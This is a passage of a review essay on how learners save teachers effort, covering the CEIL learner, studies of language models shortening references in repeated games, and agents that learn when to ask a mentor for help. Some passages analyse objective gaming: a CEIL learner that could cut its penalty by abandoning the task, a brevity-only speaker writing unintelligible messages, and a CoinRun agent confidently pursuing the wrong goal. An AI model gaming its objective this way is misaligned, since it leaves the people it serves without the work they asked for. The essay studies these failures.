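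Zheng and colleagues point out that older methods are special cases of this protocol. It becomes hierarchical imitation learning if the learner can only state intentions and receive corrections, and reinforcement learning with sparse rewards if the learner can only execute the main task and receive a score at the end. A CEIL learner can switch between the two within one episode. It might ask for corrections while planning how to get coal, then hit the pig without discussing it. The teacher could also describe an execution in words instead of scoring it, as in ILIAD, but Zheng and colleagues chose scores to keep the algorithm simple.

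### What the learner tries to minimise

Zheng and colleagues want the learner to minimise long-term communication effort, meaning the total price of the teacher's replies from the next episode until the learner has mastered the task:

J(π₁) = E[ C(τ₁) + C(τ₂) + … + C(τ_N) ]

Here π₁ is the policy the learner will use next, τₙ is what happens in episode n, and C(τₙ) is the teacher's effort in that episode. E is the average over possible training outcomes. N is the number of training rounds needed to bring the learner's task error to zero. The task error rises with the number of wrong intentions the learner states and falls as its execution scores rise.

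The learner cannot calculate this sum. The amount episode 500 adds to it depends on the policy the learner will have by then, so the learner would have to simulate 499 rounds of training for every policy it was considering.

The price of the next episode is different, because it depends only on the policy the learner is about to use. Reinforcement learning can reduce it directly. For the remaining episodes, Zheng and colleagues try to reduce how many there are. They assume that a policy with a smaller task error will take fewer episodes to perfect. The learner therefore minimises

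J_com(π) + J_err(π)

where J_com is the expected price of the next episode and J_err is the task error.

They acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold. One stubborn misunderstanding could take longer to correct than ten small ones. Because the two terms are added together, the size of the effort penalties also determines how the learner trades effort against mistakes. If the penalties were ten times as high, it would accept more mistakes to save its teacher the same number of replies.

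A learner that minimised only J_com would soon stop planning aloud and just execute "bake pork", for a J_com of 0.20 per episode. It would then be back to learning from sparse rewards. Suppose the task consisted of four subtasks, and the learner succeeded at each one half the time. It would complete the whole task in one attempt out of 16, so a pass/fail score at the end would give about 0.34 bits of information. Separate scores for the four subtasks would give 4 bits. J_com would rise to 0.84, which includes stating each subtask, but the scores would give nearly three times as much information per unit of J_com.

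With the published penalties, this learner could reduce its total penalty even further by giving up. If it dropped "bake pork" at the start, the stack would be empty and the episode would end with only the 0.05 penalty for a wrong statement. The experiments may have prevented this, but without J_err the objective would not.

A learner that minimised only J_err would have little reason to move on from small tasks. Once it could reliably get coal, hit the pig and finish the baking, its task error would be zero, and it could go on announcing every part, with a teacher effort of 0.62 per episode. To reduce that effort to 0.20, it would have to attempt something it might get wrong.

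With both terms, the learner starts with small tasks because it can learn those fastest. It occasionally tries a larger one at random and learns what that task involves from the corrections and scores. As its error rate on the larger task falls, that task becomes the better choice because it requires less effort from the teacher. Zheng and colleagues stress that the objective contains no explicit reward for abstraction.

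### How the policy is updated

A neural network estimates Q(s, u; i), the value of taking action u in state s when the current intention is i. Apart from occasional exploration, the learner takes the action with the highest value. The reward for each action is the negative of its assigned penalty.

After each episode, the algorithm draws a batch of steps from its record of past episodes and adjusts the network in two ways. To reduce effort, it uses standard Q-learning, which minimises the average of

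( Q(s, u; i) − [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′; i′) ] )²

where r is the reward, s′ and i′ are the state and intention after the action, and the maximum is over the next action u′. The discount factor γ makes later prices count slightly less. In plain words, the value of an action should equal its own reward plus the value of the best action that can follow it. In step 5 of the table, stating "hit pig" costs 0.01 and leads to two executions that cost 0.40 together. With γ = 1, training moves its value towards −0.41.

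To reduce errors, the algorithm uses a margin loss:

max( 0, λ + max Q(s, u; i) − Q(s, u*; i) )

Here u* is the teacher's correction, and the inner maximum covers every action except u* and execution. The loss is zero only when the correct intention's value exceeds every other intention's value by at least λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the learner gives "get iron" a value of −0.5 and "get coal" a value of −0.6. If the correct answer is "get coal", the loss is 0.2, and training raises the value of "get coal" and lowers that of "get iron" until "get coal" is higher by at least 0.1. Because the comparison leaves out execution, a correction changes which intention the learner prefers to state but does not directly discourage it from executing an intention instead of stating one.

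To learn from scores, the algorithm treats the learner's own primitive actions as if they were corrections and multiplies the margin loss by the score. A successful execution therefore becomes a demonstration to imitate, and an execution with a score of zero has no effect.

### Three simulated teachers

When the learner wrongly says "get iron", the teacher has several correct replies. Getting coal requires a stone pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires stone, so the teacher could say "get coal", "make stone pickaxe" or "get stone". Zheng and colleagues built three simulated teachers that choose among such replies in different ways.

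The top-down teacher always gives the most abstract correct reply, whatever the learner has said or done. According to the paper, earlier work on hierarchical learning typically assumes this kind of teacher.

The language-based teacher tries to match the learner's level. If T_u is the number of primitive actions needed for reply u, and T_û is the number needed for what the learner said, it picks u with probability

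P(u) ∝ 1 / |T_u − T_û|

The performance-based teacher tracks how often the learner has recently succeeded at each intention. It picks each reply with probability proportional to that success rate, so it mostly recommends things the learner can do.

To see how much the replies can differ, suppose "get iron" takes 45 actions and the three correct replies have the lengths and success rates below.

| Reply | Actions needed | Learner's success rate | Top-down | Language-based | Performance-based |
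|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get coal" | 40 | 10% | 100% | 71% | 6% |
| "Make stone pickaxe" | 25 | 60% | 0% | 18% | 38% |
| "Get stone" | 12 | 90% | 0% | 11% | 56% |

If the learner had instead proposed something that took 10 actions, the language-based teacher would have replied "get stone" 83% of the time. When the learner proposes small steps, this teacher mostly replies with small steps. The performance-based teacher also withholds abstract replies until the learner has practised them. With either of these teachers, the learner has to start any sustained move towards larger tasks.

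### Results in the Minecraft-style world

The experiments used a 10-by-10 grid where the learner could collect materials and combine them into new items. Baking pork took 68 primitive actions on average. The learner began as an untrained network and could ask for up to 3 million replies.

Zheng and colleagues compared CEIL with DAgger, ordinary Q-learning and hierarchical imitation learning. They also tested active hierarchical imitation learning, in which the learner decides when to execute an intention by predicting whether it would succeed. This learner tries to reduce its mistakes but does not separately try to reduce the teacher's effort.

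DAgger and Q-learning, which had no names for subtasks, did not reach a high success rate even after 3 million replies. With the top-down teacher, CEIL and hierarchical imitation learning ended up at similar success rates, but CEIL reached 70% after just over 600,000 replies, while hierarchical imitation learning needed 1.5 million. With the performance-based teacher, CEIL's final success rate was also about 10 points higher. These results are averages over four training runs.

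The researchers then tested how well the learners could adapt. They trained CEIL and the two hierarchical methods to the same success rate at baking pork, then gave each a new challenge and only 10,000 more replies from the performance-based teacher. CEIL did best in every case. It beat both hierarchical methods by more than 20 percentage points at smelting silver. Its lead was smaller at baking beef and at baking pork in new layouts, where the learners could mostly rely on skills they already had.

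Zheng and colleagues found CEIL's lead on smelting silver somewhat surprising, since its objective does not directly optimize for transferable skills. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a learner that has practised whole subtasks can reuse them in a new task, while one that has relied on detailed guidance still needs it.

CEIL's stated intentions also became more abstract over time. After 2 million replies from the performance-based teacher, almost 90% of them belonged to the most abstract of four groups, compared with 20% for the active hierarchical learner and none for the ordinary hierarchical learner. The intentions of those two learners became more abstract too, but much less than CEIL's.

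At five seconds per reply, 600,000 replies would take about 830 hours, far more than a person could give. The 10,000 replies for a new task would take about 14 hours, which is at least possible.

### How much the effort term contributed

The comparison between 90% and 20% does not isolate the effect of the effort term. Zheng and colleagues describe the active hierarchical learner as CEIL without the aim of saving effort, but it also decides differently when to execute an intention. In a better test, reported in an appendix, they removed only J_com from CEIL.

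Removing it made no noticeable difference to performance with the top-down teacher, but made the learner much less efficient with the other two. One would expect this if the top-down teacher was already pushing the learner towards abstract intentions, while the others left the learner to reach them on its own.

CEIL achieved the paper's fastest result, 600,000 replies compared with 1.5 million, with the top-down teacher. The effort term hardly mattered there, so the more likely cause is that CEIL can take a single score for an execution instead of having the teacher correct its decisions one by one. This feature of the protocol is useful, but a learner could have it without being designed to reduce the teacher's effort.

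The evidence for the effort term is stronger when the teacher adapts to the learner, as people probably do. In Woods and Seifi's user study, participants began with high-level requests, such as swapping a knife and a spoon. The plain language model often failed at these, so participants using it gradually switched to step-by-step commands. One complained of having to split a single task into six or seven prompts. These participants adjusted to what the machine could do, much as the performance-based teacher does. If the machine never tries anything larger, they may have no reason to return to high-level requests.

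### What the designers supplied

No person has taught a CEIL learner in a published experiment. Zheng and colleagues propose future tests with real people or with a simulated teacher that uses more realistic language. Their current simulated teachers never make mistakes, and they know which intentions are correct in every state because they have the full tree of tasks and subtasks. A person teaching a robot to cook would have to work out the subtasks while teaching, and might leave some out.

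The learner also starts with a list of intentions, which a designer could take from a source such as the game's wiki. It isn't told which intentions are more abstract and has to learn this through practice. The network receives each intention as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the intention's place on the list. These vectors encode no similarity between "get stone" and "make stone pickaxe", even though the English phrases share a word.

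This limits how far CEIL reproduces what Alice does for Bob. The teacher can add a new task's name to the list but cannot define that name in one sentence using names the learner knows. Rosie could plan how to "store" an object as soon as its teacher had defined the word, whereas a CEIL learner has to build up the meaning of a new name from corrections and scores over many episodes. Zheng and colleagues call the language productive because the learner can express a task as a series of other tasks, but this is a weaker form of productivity than defining new words.

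They also did not measure effort on real people. The designers assigned an effort value to each type of reply, regardless of how long a reply is or how hard it is to work out. CEIL gives a score 20 times the effort value of a confirmation, whereas Le and colleagues gave checking a result the same value as labelling one step. Either could be right, depending on the task. A glance is enough to see that a lamp is on, but judging a meal takes longer. The reported comparisons also count every reply equally instead of weighting it by effort. Going from the seven-step episode in the table to a single execution cuts the number of replies by a factor of seven but the total assigned effort by a factor of only about four.

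The figure of almost 90% also depends on how abstraction is measured. Zheng and colleagues define it by the number of primitive actions an intention covers, and their language-based teacher uses the same measure. But they formed the four groups by how close each intention is to the top of the task tree, which can rank intentions differently. "Hit pig" may be directly below "bake pork" in the tree and still take only a few moves if a pig is nearby, while "get stone" is further down but could involve a long walk. So the result shows that the learner came to name tasks near the top of the tree, but not exactly how many actions each name covered.

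CEIL is meant to save teachers effort, but these limits make it hard to predict how much it would save a person. They do not undermine the comparison between CEIL and the methods it was tested against, since the hierarchical learners also relied on task names and simulated teachers.

### Related work since CEIL

CEIL does not seem to have led to a line of direct successors. Woods and Seifi's SkillComposer, for example, also builds a vocabulary of larger actions through use, but their paper does not cite CEIL. SkillComposer chooses skills that shorten the stored programs, so any effort this saves the user is a side effect. The stored skills made up a growing share of its programs over a series of 20 requests, though Woods and Seifi warn that a very large collection could become harder for the model to use well.

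Other researchers have studied the same trade-off between short messages and shared knowledge. In *PACE* (2024), artificial agents play a building game in which one instructs the other. Each new abstraction gives them a shorter way to describe a structure, but they first have to learn to use and understand it. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026) models an instructor and a builder who can adopt a single symbol for a group of blocks once the builder has worked out the right tower. The model includes a penalty for learning a new symbol, which the researchers varied across simulations. CEIL has no such penalty and counts an unfamiliar term against the learner only through the mistakes the learner makes with it, so its objective leaves out any time the teacher spends explaining.

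Zheng and colleagues also wanted to give language models an incentive to save effort, but thought it unclear how to do so effectively. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) proposes TACT, a method that chooses between possible revisions of an agent's message by weighing progress towards a goal against the effort of communicating. A teacher model receives the chosen revision and gives feedback on the agent's original message. The agent learns from this feedback without seeing the revision. The setting is negotiation and other social conversation rather than learning a task from an instructor.

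The closest test with people and physical robots may be *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024). A high-level policy turns camera images into an English instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy carries it out. A person watching can say "stop" and give a different instruction, which the robot follows immediately. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on these corrections. They compare this to DAgger, except that the teacher corrects the high-level policy's instructions rather than the robot's movements.

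The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. Before any corrections, a two-armed robot packing a small bag got one object in 65% of the time and two objects in 20% of the time, and it never got all three in. Spoken corrections during the task raised success at each stage by 25 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the robot did 20 to 45 points better than at first without any help. Retraining also improved performance on two other tasks, making trail mix and cleaning a plate, by 15 to 25 points. Each result comes from 20 trials.

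Shi and colleagues also tried replacing the English instructions with one-hot codes like those in CEIL. The robot did worse and sometimes produced instructions that made no sense. The bag task alone had 1,200 different instructions, and the researchers think English helped because the robot could use the similarities between them. An agent with a short list of Minecraft tasks may not need those similarities, but a household robot probably would.

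This robot's instructions to itself became more detailed as it learned, whereas CEIL's learner becomes more abstract. At first, the robot mostly gave itself instructions for the main parts of the task. After retraining, it added small corrections, such as opening the gripper wider before trying to grasp something again. It needed less help because it had learned to give itself the detailed instructions that people had been giving it. CEIL's learner can also break down a task that it cannot yet do in one go, but its objective penalizes this. Breaking tasks down may remain worthwhile for a robot whose grip sometimes slips.

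## Whether language models shorten their messages as people do

CEIL's learner favoured larger intentions only after its designers added a penalty for the teacher's replies. People who work together seem to save effort without such a penalty. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how they do this using the repeated reference game, in which one partner, the director, describes a figure and the other, the matcher, picks it out from a set. The same figures reappear round after round, so researchers can follow how the description of each one changes.

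### From a sentence to a name

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's 1986 version, two students sat at tables with a screen between them. Each had cards showing the same 12 tangrams, which are black shapes made from seven simple pieces and had no obvious names. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her cards in the same order as his, and they could talk as much as they liked. The researchers then shuffled the cards and the pair started again, for six trials in all. Eight pairs took part.

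On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the third trial, this had become "the person ice skating, with two arms", and from the fourth it was just "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Accuracy did not fall much, since the overall error rate was only 2%.

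Directors went through the cards in order, so fewer figures remained towards the end of each trial. On the first trial, descriptions got 4.6 words shorter with each card. If directors were giving only enough information to single out a figure from those remaining, descriptions should have shortened just as quickly on the last trial, but they shortened by only 0.4 words per card. By then, the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on.

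The matchers helped produce these descriptions. They asked for more detail in 36% of placements on the first trial, compared with 3% on the last. Krauss and Weinheimer had found in 1964 that people shorten their phrases when they refer to the same figure repeatedly. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, this happened only if the listener could speak in return.

Practice at the game explains only part of the improvement. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), a study of 163 pairs, people got faster at choosing tangrams in general, but they improved significantly more on repeated ones.

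### Learning from television scripts

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) replaced the pictures with words, so that poor vision could not explain a model's failure. The speaker saw four related items, such as a cleaning bucket, a kitchen broom, a laundry basket and a dustpan, and had to describe one without using any of the words on the cards. Each item came up six times, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the listener.

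The researchers tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and smaller versions of Gemma and Llama. None became more concise. Their messages often got longer, and the models introduced new words for items they had already described.

The models produced short, stable descriptions only when the prompt spelled out the procedure, including which words to take from the previous message and when to stop shortening. Telling them that every token had a cost made almost no difference to message length. Telling them to write less each round did shorten the messages, but three of the four models kept changing their wording, so the listener had to work out a new description each time.

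Hua and colleagues then trained Gemma and Llama on examples from 2,000 television scripts. A program searched the scripts for things that characters mentioned again in fewer words. In an episode of *Frasier*, for instance, "the Seattle Christmas parade" later becomes "the parade". The researchers turned each example into a preference pair, which is one conversation with two possible next lines. The preferred line used the short phrase, and the other repeated the long one. Training made the models more likely to produce the preferred line and less likely to produce the other.

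A model trained only on these 11,106 pairs might use short phrases for things that nobody had mentioned yet, so the researchers added 10,135 pairs that favoured the full phrase at first mention. They also taught the models to write a special marker before each repeated mention.

After training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26% over the game, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, from 48 to 42. Gemma began one game by calling a bowl a round, white thing bigger than the plates but smaller than the pot, and ended by calling it "the round thing". The listener's accuracy rose as the messages got shorter. Neither model had been trained on this game, and training changed their scores on a test of general abilities by less than one point.

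Human speakers shortened their messages to an average of 17 characters. But Hua and colleagues excluded from that average the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the rules required it. Vaduguru and colleagues' study, described next, classed 15 of its 42 human speakers as inconsistent in the same way. So settling on a short description is common but far from universal, at least among people who play these games online.

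### Rewarding success and brevity

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used no human examples of shortening. They had two models play the game with each other, using sets of four images:

1. The speaker model sees the images, the target and the game so far, and writes four possible descriptions.
2. The listener model makes a guess from each description.
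3. The algorithm picks the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It pairs this description with every longer one and every one that failed.
4. Training teaches the speaker to prefer the chosen description in each pair.

Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 8, 5 and 3 words, and the listener guesses correctly only from the first two. The 8-word description wins. Later in the game, the listener has already seen a longer description of that image together with the answer, so 5 words may be enough, in which case the 5-word description wins.

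The algorithm never compares a description with what the speaker wrote earlier in the game. Messages get shorter because short ones work better once the partners share a history. Unlike CEIL's designers, Vaduguru and colleagues did not have to decide how to weigh effort against mistakes, because a successful description always ranks above a failed one and length matters only among successful descriptions.

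When a trained Gemma model played with human listeners, its messages about photographs shrank by 41% over the game, while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages shrank by 29% and success rose by 27%. In one set of photographs, the model stopped mentioning kites because they did not distinguish the target from another image.

On the last repetition, people responded significantly faster to this model than to models that had not learned to be brief. Response time is a more direct measure of effort than the effort values CEIL's designers assigned to replies, although these people were receiving descriptions, not teaching an agent. In the photograph games, the listeners expressed no clear preference between the models.

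Each reward did much less alone:

- With a reward only for success, people understood the model better than the one trained on both, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game.
- With a reward only for brevity, messages were short but hard to understand. On photographs, accuracy fell to near chance, which is one in four. The researchers tested this version only with simulated listeners.

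Vaduguru and colleagues warn that brevity could conflict with other aims. For example, a model that recommends a product might persuade someone quickly by leaving out important information.

### People and models as partners

In those tests, the model always spoke and the person always listened, so the model never had to adopt a name the person had proposed. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners swap roles after every turn. Each pair took 50 turns describing 10 tangrams, so each figure came up five times. After every turn, both partners saw which figure was correct. The model was GPT-5, which received nearly the same instructions as the 109 human participants.

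The last column of the table shows how closely the wording of each description matched the pair's previous description of the same figure. A score of 1 would mean both used the same set of words.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per message | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to about 99% | 58 to 56 | Ended about twice as high as for two people |
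| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | Ended at about 30 | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 settled on shared descriptions but hardly shortened them. Mixed pairs improved a little on all three measures but remained far less accurate than either of the other kinds of pair.

People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs but only 5% in model pairs, where the rest were mostly geometric or a mixture. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the model did not adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was not significantly more likely to reuse its wording if the last description had worked.

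Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, with a similar proportion of analogies. GPT-5 also began to reuse successful descriptions more than failed ones. After the game, 59% of its partners thought it was human, compared with 12% for GPT-5 with the ordinary prompt and 84% for real people.

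Mixed pairs were still significantly less accurate than human pairs, and their wording overlapped less. They were more accurate than with the ordinary prompt, but the difference only just reached statistical significance.

With the same prompt, two copies of GPT-5 communicated briefly, consistently and accurately, though the researchers had developed the prompt by testing it on such pairs. The researchers suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. For example, GPT-5 might interpret a shape as a leaping dancer, while a person sees something else. The experiments fit this explanation but did not test it directly.

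### Results with newer models

Other recent studies disagree about how well two models can adapt to each other. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a director described photographs of 12 baskets to a partner in each of four rounds, and the two could converse freely. The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of human and GPT-5.2 in the two roles.

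Only human pairs became more accurate, gaining about 4 percentage points per round while using about 75 fewer words. Model pairs lost about 5 points per round, and their messages did not get significantly shorter despite instructions to use concise language. When GPT-5.2 directed and a person matched, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round.

This is very different from the 99% accuracy that Jones and colleagues' model pairs reached. In that study, the partners swapped roles and described one figure per turn, and the model used some reasoning, which Zeng and colleagues had turned off to keep replies quick. Any of these differences might have contributed to the gap in accuracy.

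Two models that use the same words may not have agreed on them during the game. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking rounds in which two different pairs described the same figure at a similar stage, then comparing wording across the pairs as if the speakers had been partners. If shared wording comes from a shared history, these artificial pairs should overlap less than real ones. The overlap was lower for people, but for GPT-5 it was statistically indistinguishable from that in real pairs.

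So two copies of GPT-5 may use similar descriptions only because they are the same model. Jones and colleagues had argued against this explanation because their model pairs did badly at first and improved later. Wang and colleagues' result does not rule out some learning in that game, but it shows that similar wording is weak evidence that two models have reached an agreement.

The GPT-5 pairs in Wang and colleagues' study succeeded in 95% of rounds, but they used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for human pairs. They all worked from images from a single human game, so the results cover a narrow range of situations.

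*TRACE* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhao and Conwell, who tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while model pairs did not form comparable conventions. The most recent model in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, so models released later in 2026 might behave differently.

### What it takes to save effort

Zheng and colleagues based CEIL on the view that efficient communication needs both a flexible language and a motive to save effort. The reference games are strong evidence that a flexible language alone is not enough. The models could use all of English and see their earlier messages, but they mostly did not become more concise without special training or prompting.

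An incentive to save effort isn't enough either. The model rewarded only for brevity wrote short messages because nothing in its training required anyone to understand them. CEIL avoids this failure by including task errors in its objective.

It is less clear that the model itself needs such a motive. Hua and colleagues never penalized their models for using more words during training. The models learned to shorten phrases by imitating scripts, whose writers presumably had reasons to be brief. Hua and colleagues note that their models are not aware of advantages and drawbacks and only learn patterns in the data. Imitation can apparently pass on some of the habit without the reason for it, although the models still fell well short of people.

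All of these studies used ordinary language, so they can't show how much flexibility is necessary. A better test would vary both the vocabulary and the reward in the same game. Jones and colleagues' results also suggest that the partners must interpret things similarly enough for a short name to mean the same thing to both.

A learner's ability to understand short messages may matter more for teaching than its ability to write them. Hua and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models came close to human performance as listeners, even though they did not shorten their own messages. If models can understand short messages without writing them, a teacher could start using short names before the learner does. But Zeng and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy when a person described figures for GPT-5.2 to match, though the person's descriptions got shorter. Their task had more figures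 and allowed longer conversations, so success as a listener in a simple game may not carry over to more complex ones.

### Names for pictures and names for goals

Agreeing on a name for a picture is much easier than agreeing on a goal. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's game, both partners had the same 12 figures. Picking one from the full set takes about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12). A check at the end of each trial revealed any mistakes. A teacher and a robot have no complete list of possible goals to choose from, and they may disagree for a long time before they find out.

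Suppose a family teaches a robot to set "the Sunday table" on three Sundays when four people are at home. The family is happy with the result and soon uses only the name. But the robot may have learned to set four places, while the family meant a place for everyone, and they will discover the difference only when a guest comes. By the standards of a reference game, the name was already a perfect convention, because it was short and stable and had worked every time.

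A building game comes somewhat closer to teaching a task. In *Emergence of compositional abstractions in human*, one person sees a picture of two towers and tells another how to build them from domino-shaped blocks. One speaker first described where to put individual blocks, and later just asked for an "upside down u" at a particular spot. The short name stands for several actions and the structure they produce. The builder could put the blocks down in a different order and still get it right.

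But the person giving the instructions still had an exact picture of the finished structure, so it was clear whether the builder had succeeded. There is no such picture for an instruction like "Switch on the lamp when it gets dark", so the teacher and learner also have to agree on how dark it must be and what to do if someone is asleep.

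## When the learner should ask, and what teaching costs people

A robot that has to switch on the lamp "when it gets dark" can guess how dark it must be, or it can ask. A wrong guess and a question both inconvenience the family, so the robot needs to estimate which is likely to be worse.

### Comparing a mistake with a question

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood an instruction, and a question takes 30 seconds of its owner's time. If the mistake would take two minutes to put right, acting costs 12 seconds on average, so the robot should go ahead. If the mistake would spoil a box of eggs and mean a 20-minute trip to the shop, acting costs two minutes on average, so the robot should ask. The rule is to ask when

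p × M > c

where p is the probability of a mistake, M is its cost and c is the cost of the question. For the eggs, a question is worthwhile whenever p is above 2.5%.

This assumes that the owner always answers correctly. If the owner's answers are wrong with probability q, asking saves only (p − q) × M. Suppose p is 10% and a mistake wastes six minutes. An owner who is always right would save the robot 36 seconds on average, which justifies a 30-second question. An owner who is wrong 4% of the time would save it only about 22 seconds, less than the question takes.

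The answer must also be able to change what the robot does. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) applies a similar rule to a programming agent, which should ask when missing information could materially change the result and make other choices itself. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents can tell which missing facts matter in 43 planning tasks. Some of the facts changed the best plan, while others were worded similarly but did not affect it. Agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not.

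*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that learning by trial and error works only if every possible mistake can be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can learn to do well even when some mistakes are irreversible, if it can ask a mentor and apply the answers to similar situations. The number of questions grows more slowly than time. If it were the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million.

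### Learning what to ask for

*Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) penalized a learner for every question, to reflect the teacher's limited patience. The learner decided only whether to ask, because the task fixed the type of question. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) also let the agent choose what to ask for.

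Their example is a household robot looking for a new rice cooker, an object it has never heard of. It can make three kinds of request:

- It can ask where it is, and learn that it is in the living room next to a couch.
- It can ask for more detail about the goal, and learn that the cooker is in the kitchen next to a sink.
- It can ask for an easier subgoal, such as finding the statue in the hallway.

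Otherwise it moves, or declares its current goal finished. It keeps unfinished goals in a stack, as CEIL's learner does.

In the experiments, the agent received a penalty of 0.01 for each request or move, and a penalty of 1 for each move it still needed to reach the goal when it stopped. Stopping five moves short therefore added the same penalty as 500 requests.

Nguyen and colleagues first trained a navigation policy in simulated houses, using detailed descriptions of the agent's surroundings. They then froze this policy and gave it poorer descriptions, to imitate the imperfect perception of a robot in a real home. A second policy learned by reinforcement learning when to move, when to ask, and which requests helped the agent get closer to the goal. Its inputs included the navigation policy's probabilities for the next move.

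The researchers chose not to train the agent on questions that people ask, because a robot may need different ones. People recognise objects easily and rarely ask what is next to them, but a robot with poor perception might need to.

The table shows how often the agent reached the right place.

| Agent | New starting room | New kind of object | New house |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
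| About as many requests, mostly at random times | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Learned requests | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Learned requests, with perfect navigation to subgoals | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

In new houses, help raised success by 16.8 points. Asking at mostly random times accounted for 9.7 of those points, and learning when to ask added the other 7.1. The learned policy typically asked about the goal once, at the start. It asked for most subgoals in the middle of an episode, after trying and failing to reach the main goal.

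The last row shows that the agent often failed because it could not follow the answers. It also gave up at the first step of every task when Nguyen and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.5 for every request and every move.

The assistant was a program that was always available and had access to the agent's position, the goal and the best route. The navigation policy did not learn from the assistant's answers, so the agent would need the same help again the next day.

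### Confident in the wrong goal

An agent can use p × M > c only if it has a reasonable estimate of p. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* with a CoinRun agent that had learned to head for the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. They trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

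They tried five rules for when to ask, all based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One triggered a request when the probability of the agent's most likely action was low, and another when the raw score behind that probability was low. Two more applied the same tests to the action the agent had picked. The fifth triggered a request when the entropy of the agent's choices was high, meaning it spread its probability over many actions.

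With any of these rules, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, and no rule was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself.

The rules measured uncertainty about which button to press, and an agent can be very sure of that while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose it gives "jump right" a probability of 98% as it approaches the coin, and treats the other 2% as its chance of a mistake. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a question, acting seems only a fifth as bad as asking. The agent's estimate may be accurate if the goal is to reach the right-hand end, but jumping over the coin is a mistake if the goal is to get the coin. The agent's uncertainty rises only at the wall, where it no longer has an obvious next move.

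Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what observations look like in training and flags unusual ones. It did barely better than the five rules when given the game images, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when given the agent's internal representation of the images, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin being in the middle of the level.

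Asking at random did significantly better than all five uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detector. The researchers suspect that random requests came early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much better request policies could be, the researchers trained two directly on levels with moved coins, which a designer usually could not do before deployment. Both got the coin more often than the mentor did on its own. The policy that received the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal representation, asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges.

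Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from how another policy used that state. But the conclusion fits an earlier finding by Langosco and colleagues that seeing a coin had no clear effect on how much reward their agent predicted. If an agent has not learned to represent coins, measuring its uncertainty will not show when it should ask about one.

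### What later studies found

Several of the same researchers continued this work in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), where a novice agent in 19 simulated environments could hand control to an expert and take it back later. Because the novice had never worked with an expert in training, the researchers chose its rule for asking by simulating the situation in advance. In the simulation, a deliberately weakened copy of the novice could hand control to the real novice, which acted as the expert.

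They compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random at a preset frequency was one of the stronger methods. Anomaly detection had beaten the uncertainty rules in the mentor study, but here it did worse than them in 10 environments. The environments tested many kinds of change, including harder levels and new block colours, so not all of them involve an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

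Danesh and colleagues also trained request policies with access to the real expert and test conditions. In 15 environments, policies given the raw observations did better than those given only the novice's internal signals. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop a useful, easily readable sense of when it needs help.

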